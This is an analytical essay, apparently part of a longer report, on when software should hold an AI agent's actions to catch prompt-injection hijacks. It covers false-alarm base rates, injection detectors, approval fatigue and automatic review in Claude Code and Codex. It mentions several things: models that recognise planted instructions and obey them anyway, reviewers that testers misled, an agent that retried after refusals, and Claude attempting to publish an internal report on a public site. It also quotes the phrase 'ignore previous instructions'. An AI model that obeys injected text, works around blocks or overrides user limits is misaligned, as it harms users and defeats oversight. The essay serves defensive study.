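Software that paused every action an agent proposed would have interrupted almost every hijack described so far, but it would be unusable. The published cases show how often a trigger catches a hijack, but not how often it would interrupt harmless work, because they include no harmless sessions. Nearly all real sessions are harmless, so a trigger that caught every past hijack might still interrupt too much ordinary work to be useful.

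### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose that 1 session in 100,000 contains a hijack, and that a trigger fires in 90% of hijacked sessions and 1% of harmless ones. These numbers are invented. In a million sessions, they give the following counts:

| | Hijacked sessions | Harmless sessions |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 10 | 999,990 |
| One trigger fires | 9 | About 10,000 |
| Two independent triggers both fire | About 8 | About 100 |

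With one trigger, about 1 alarm in 1,100 is real. If *p* is the share of sessions with a hijack, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is *pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*). When *p* is this small, the false alarm rate matters far more than the catch rate. A perfect catch rate would raise the share of real alarms only to about 1 in 1,000, but cutting false alarms from 1% to 0.1% would raise it to about 1 in 110.

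Software could instead hold an action only when two such triggers both fire. If the triggers are independent, the catch rate falls to 0.9², or 81%, and the false alarm rate falls to 0.01², or 0.01%. About 1 alarm in 13 is then real. A security team could investigate 13 alarms to find one hijack, so lowering the catch rate by 9 percentage points seems worthwhile.

### Why two triggers are rarely independent

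The calculation assumes that a false alarm from one trigger doesn't make a false alarm from the other more likely. In practice, both often have the same innocent cause. A developer testing a security tool may read text full of sample attacks, contact unfamiliar servers and handle credentials, which could set off triggers 1, 4 and 5 together. If the second trigger fires in half of the sessions where the first gives a false alarm, a million sessions produce about 5,000 false alarms instead of 100, and only about 1 alarm in 620 is real.

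Requiring two triggers to fire also helps attackers, because they have to avoid only one. *WAInjectBench* (2025), a test of injection detectors for web agents, found that a combination of text detectors caught substantially more of some kinds of attack than the best single detector. The detectors were evidently catching different attacks, so a rule that required them to agree would miss many of those attacks.

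Two checks are closer to independent if they look at different things. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes such a pair in the company's coding agent. One check scans what the agent reads for planted instructions. The other evaluates each proposed action using only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, so planted text can't influence it directly. But Anthropic combines them to catch more attacks, not to reduce false alarms. The scan adds a warning to the agent's context, and the action check can block a call even if the scan raised no alert.

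### How rare planted instructions are on the web

Nobody knows how many sessions contain a hijack, but researchers have measured how many web pages contain planted instructions. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses from October 2025 for 3,963 telltale phrases, such as "ignore previous instructions", and reviewed the matches. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about 1 page in 124,000.

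The search also matched harmless pages, since tutorials and news articles about prompt injection quote the same phrases. It wrongly matched only about 1 page in 110,000, but real injections were about as rare, so more than half of the matches were false.

Most of the real injections were not meant to steal anything either. After adding two more sources, Khodayari and colleagues had 15,387 confirmed injections. Of these, 8,894 were meant to disrupt AI systems, mostly by making them produce nonsense, and 4,093 told AI systems not to reuse personal or copyrighted material. Only 13 were meant to extract data. Even a perfect injection detector would therefore usually stop an agent because of a prank or a copyright notice.

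Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarise 100 of the pages in four formats. Small models followed the planted instruction in only 4.2% of trials, and closed commercial models in 0.6%.

Google reported similar findings in April 2026 from its own scan of the public web. Simple phrase matching mostly found harmless text, and the few attempts at data theft were crude. But malicious injections rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, and Google expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated.

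These counts are a poor guide to the risk in a mailbox. Web crawls don't cover email or private documents, and an attacker targeting a particular company would have little reason to put malicious instructions on a random web page. A phrase search would also have missed the EchoLeak email, which never mentioned AI.

### Detectors on harmless text

False alarm rates vary widely between detectors. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested 15 detectors on text that agents receive from their tools. Liu replayed the correct tool calls from two sets of agent tasks, AgentDojo and τ-bench, without any attack or language model, so the resulting text was certain to be harmless. The detectors flagged between 0% and 93% of these outputs at their normal settings.

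Flagging a fairly low share of texts can still interrupt many tasks, because one task involves several texts. The detector PIGuard flagged 29.5% of AgentDojo outputs, which would have interrupted 59.8% of the tasks. One flagged output was a message confirming a password update.

Liu also adjusted each detector to flag 1% of harmless outputs, the rate in the invented example. The best detector, Horizon-Labs, then caught 82% of the injections in AgentDojo and all of those in τ-bench. PIGuard caught only 2% in AgentDojo, but 95% in BIPIA, a test of injections in emails, tables and code. PIGuard's training data included more than a thousand texts from BIPIA, while Horizon-Labs was trained on text that resembled tool output. A company therefore has to test detectors on its own agent's data rather than choose one from a published score alone.

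Text about computer security is especially hard for detectors to classify. Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, found that a detector with a nearly perfect score on its own test data flagged about a third of harmless security-related texts from public collections. They chose these texts to provoke mistakes, so the rate on everyday text should be lower. No threshold solved the problem of false alarms for any of the three detectors they trained themselves. *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) reports that a layered defence flagged 5.7% of harmless search results. Most of these contained instruction-like language, as technical documentation does.

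The invented example used a rate of 1% per session, which is much stricter than 1% per text. If an agent reads 50 texts in a session and each has a 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is about 40%. To keep the session rate at 1%, the detector could flag only about 1 harmless text in 5,000. Horizon-Labs flagged none of the 339 AgentDojo outputs, but these are far too few to establish a rate that low. It flagged 0.7% of the 1,533 outputs from τ-bench.

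### Meeting, recognising and obeying an injection

A detector can correctly flag an attack that would have failed anyway. An agent can fail to recognise an injection, recognise it and refuse, or recognise it and obey anyway. In October 2026, Gupta and Tembey tested whether signals inside a model can distinguish these outcomes (*Are You Reading the Right Thing?*).

They gave 2,000 attacks to each of two open models, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B, and compared the attacks with 1,000 harmless texts in the same format. An attack succeeded if the model's response clearly followed the planted instruction. 800 attacks succeeded on Qwen and 569 on Gemma. For each of five methods, the table gives the chance that the method scored a random attack above a random harmless text. Guessing would give 50%.

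| Method | What it measures | Qwen: successful attacks | Qwen: failed attacks | Gemma: successful attacks | Gemma: failed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | Attention moving away from the user's instruction | 95% | 69% | 89% | 64% |
| Exposure probe | Signs that the model has just met an injection | 87% | 81% | 86% | 62% |
| Role Confusion | Outside text that the model represents like a system instruction | 82% | 63% | 80% | 76% |
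| J-Lens | Attack-related concepts inside the model | 75% | 85% | 52% | 79% |
| PIShield | Differences between injected and clean prompts | 64% | 90% | 82% | 98% |

PIShield and J-Lens detected failed attacks better than successful ones. Gupta and Tembey suggest that a model can easily recognise a blatant injection and so easily refuse it, while a subtle one leaves a weaker trace but influences the answer more. Attention Tracker did best on successful attacks, probably because a model has to draw on the planted text to obey it. These results fit Sinha's finding that a monitor can detect attacks well and still miss most of what separates a harmful run from a safe one.

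A model can recognise an attack and still fail to resist it. Gupta and Tembey cite a study of 634 steps in which a probe had correctly flagged an injection. In 47% of them, the model explicitly recognised the risk but took no defensive action. Khodayari and colleagues saw six cases in which a model warned about the planted instruction and followed it anyway.

These results don't yet give a usable trigger. The researchers set no alarm threshold, so the scores don't show how many harmless texts each method would flag. They also tested only two fairly small models with one prompt format, and chose the attacks partly because they had succeeded. Most companies that buy an assistant can't read the model's internal signals because they don't run the model themselves.

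### Which triggers ordinary work sets off

There are direct measurements for the detector alert and some for task mismatch. The other entries below are estimates based on how people use these products.

| Trigger | How often it would fire on ordinary work | Typical harmless cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detector alert | From almost never to most tool outputs, depending on the detector | Documentation or an article about security |
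| 2. Untrusted text in context | In almost every session with email or the web | A message from a new customer |
| 3. Task mismatch | Often, if software reads requests strictly | A vague request, or a detour around an error |
| 4. New destination | Constantly in web research, seldom in work on one project | A website the user has never visited |
| 5. Sensitive content going out | Seldom for credentials, often for private data | An email to the HR department |
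| 6. Wider audience | Seldom | Publishing finished work |
| 7. Changed component | At every update | A routine new version |
| 8. Unusual action or rate | Often for first-time actions, seldom for a high limit on amounts | A new project |

Untrusted text did best as a warning signal in the researchers' demonstrations, but it is nearly useless by itself because email assistants and customer-service agents process such text all the time. Invariant's one-repository rule has a similar problem because a developer whose product spans several repositories would trigger it in most sessions.

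For task mismatch, the false alarm rate depends on what the software compares with the request. Liu asked two general-purpose models whether a tool's output tried to make the assistant do something the user hadn't requested. The models flagged about 5% of harmless τ-bench outputs, enough to interrupt 9% to 10% of tasks. Giving the user's request to a small detector called Sheltron raised its false alarm rate on τ-bench from 4.4% to 69.7%, though its developers may not have intended that use. Checks that compare the agent's actions with the request raise fewer false alarms, as Anthropic's figures below show.

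The wider-audience trigger should be rare because people seldom move private material to a public place, and they usually know when they do. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a related check that Claude Code makes before a code upload or pull request runs, to see whether the destination is public, private or trusted. In one case inside the company, a report failed to upload to an internal drive, and the check blocked Claude when it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead.

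No attacker was involved in that case, but the alarm was still useful. Wang and colleagues' catalogue suggests that harmful accidents are far more common than harmful hijacks, and a trigger that catches both produces more real alarms for each false one. If 1 session in 1,000 contained an action worth stopping, about 1 in 12 alarms from the single trigger in the invented example would be real.

### How people answer approval prompts

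How much harm a false alarm does depends on how the agent responds to it. Many agents ask the user for approval, and Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. This doesn't necessarily mean they are careless, since most of the prompts probably concern safe commands that a careful user would also approve.

The experiment in which testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands is better evidence. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have cared less than real users would. If real users behaved the same way, a trigger that caught 90% of hijacks and then asked the user whether to proceed would stop only about 12% of all hijacks.

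Many people also set their agents to skip the prompts. In June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had a rule that automatically allowed some commands, and nearly all of these users had a rule broad enough to let the agent run almost anything. OpenAI found similar rules among its own staff. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, it named a script without showing what the script would do.

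Repeated approval may also reflect fatigue or a need to keep working, rather than growing trust, according to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and very experienced users in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They had apparently moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in. That can keep a prolonged mistake from getting worse, but it is too slow for an attack like EchoLeak, where the data leaves within a fraction of a second.

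People approve fewer unsafe requests when the approval prompt gives them more context. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to judge 960 requests from an agent. With a conventional prompt, the volunteers approved 55% of the unsafe requests and 92% of the harmless ones. Another prompt repeated the user's original restriction and stated the combined effect of the agent's steps, such as sending raw invoice data to an auditor who should receive only totals. With that prompt, they approved 24% of the unsafe requests and 86% of the harmless ones.

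The improvement came mainly from giving people more information. A plain list of the same facts in time order brought unsafe approvals down to 33%, and the remaining difference between the list and the better prompt could be due to chance. The better prompt also took longer to answer, about 33 seconds compared with 16. Half the requests in the study were attacks, so participants had good reason to stay alert. Someone who sees one attack in thousands of prompts would probably do worse.

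### Replacing prompts with automatic checks

Anthropic and OpenAI have both moved from asking the user to approve an agent's actions to having another model review them. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code for individual and small-team plans. Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers had seen. OpenAI's version is called Auto-review. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) argue that frequent approval requests make people less safe, because frustrated users turn the protection off.

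OpenAI first reduces the number of actions that need review by running its coding agent, Codex, in a sandbox, a restricted area where it can edit certain files but can't reach the internet. Trębacz and colleagues give an example of 10,000 actions inside the company, of which 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and needed no review. The other 720 would each have interrupted a user under the old system. The reviewing model approved 713 of them and denied 7. Codex found a safer route in 4 of those 7 cases, so it asked the user about only 3 actions.

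Anthropic's earlier engineering post gives the clearest figures for false alarms. A fast first check wrongly flagged 8.5% of 10,000 real tool calls by the company's staff. A slower check then reconsidered the flagged calls, and together they wrongly blocked only 0.4%. This is a real example of requiring two triggers to fire, although the checks are not independent because both read the same record. Adding the second check also raised the share of missed actions from 6.6% to 17% in a set of 52 real cases where Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted.

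At a rate of 0.4% per call, a session with 25 checked calls has about a 10% chance of at least one false block. Gusto, a payroll company that uses auto mode, finds a denial in about 10% of its sessions. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the check is useful and doesn't slow people down, but the figure doesn't show how many of the denials were correct.

False blocks are tolerable here because Claude usually only has to retry. It receives the reason for the denial and looks for another way. A hijacked agent could also retry on the attacker's behalf, and one practitioner in *Let the Agent Do It?* described an agent that kept trying different approaches after several refusals. Claude Code therefore turns to the user after three denials in a row or 20 in a session.

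Both companies have an interest in showing that their checks work, and some of the evidence is weaker than it looks. In a test that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against its newest models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded without auto mode, so most of the protection came from the models themselves. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that testers misled their reviewer into approving some commands. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a much worse result from researchers at two universities. They gave Claude Code maintenance tasks that varied in ambiguity and risk, and auto mode missed 81% of the actions it should have blocked and wrongly blocked 20% of the others.

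### Fewer holds or broad confirmation?

The argument for holding fewer actions is that few are both serious and hard to undo. In Anthropic's study of autonomy, Claude judged that only 0.8% of nearly a million tool calls appeared irreversible. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends stronger warnings or extra confirmation for such actions. People are more likely to read a prompt if they see one a day, about something that matters, than if they see a hundred.

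People also seem to think harder about larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of Claude's plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes systems that replace step-by-step prompts with one decision about a plan. The coding agent Devin does this and asks again when it has finished the code. But users often reject a plan because they want a different one, so the 39% doesn't show that they would spot an attack. Users also approve the plan before the agent has read most of the outside text, so the plan protects against a hijack only if software then enforces it.

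Supporters of broad confirmation can answer that nobody knows in advance which action will matter. In the GitHub theft, the agent first read issues and private files. Reading changes nothing, so a rule that required confirmation only for irreversible actions would have let those steps through. Each email that postmark-mcp copied also looked routine. A selective system misses any attack that uses only actions its designers considered safe. Anthropic itself says auto mode is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure, and auto mode's 17% miss rate would leave someone who actually reads every prompt less protected than before.

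Few people do, at least after the first fifty. Confirmation also reduced the number of tasks one model finished in Wang and colleagues' tests. For most users, the evidence favours automatic checks on many actions and human approval for a few. The evidence is strongest for programming, where a sandbox can contain most of the work and users can undo many mistakes. An email assistant has no equivalent, because a message can't be recalled once it reaches a stranger. Holding every message to a new address might be reasonable for someone who writes to two new people a week, but a sales team would soon switch it off.
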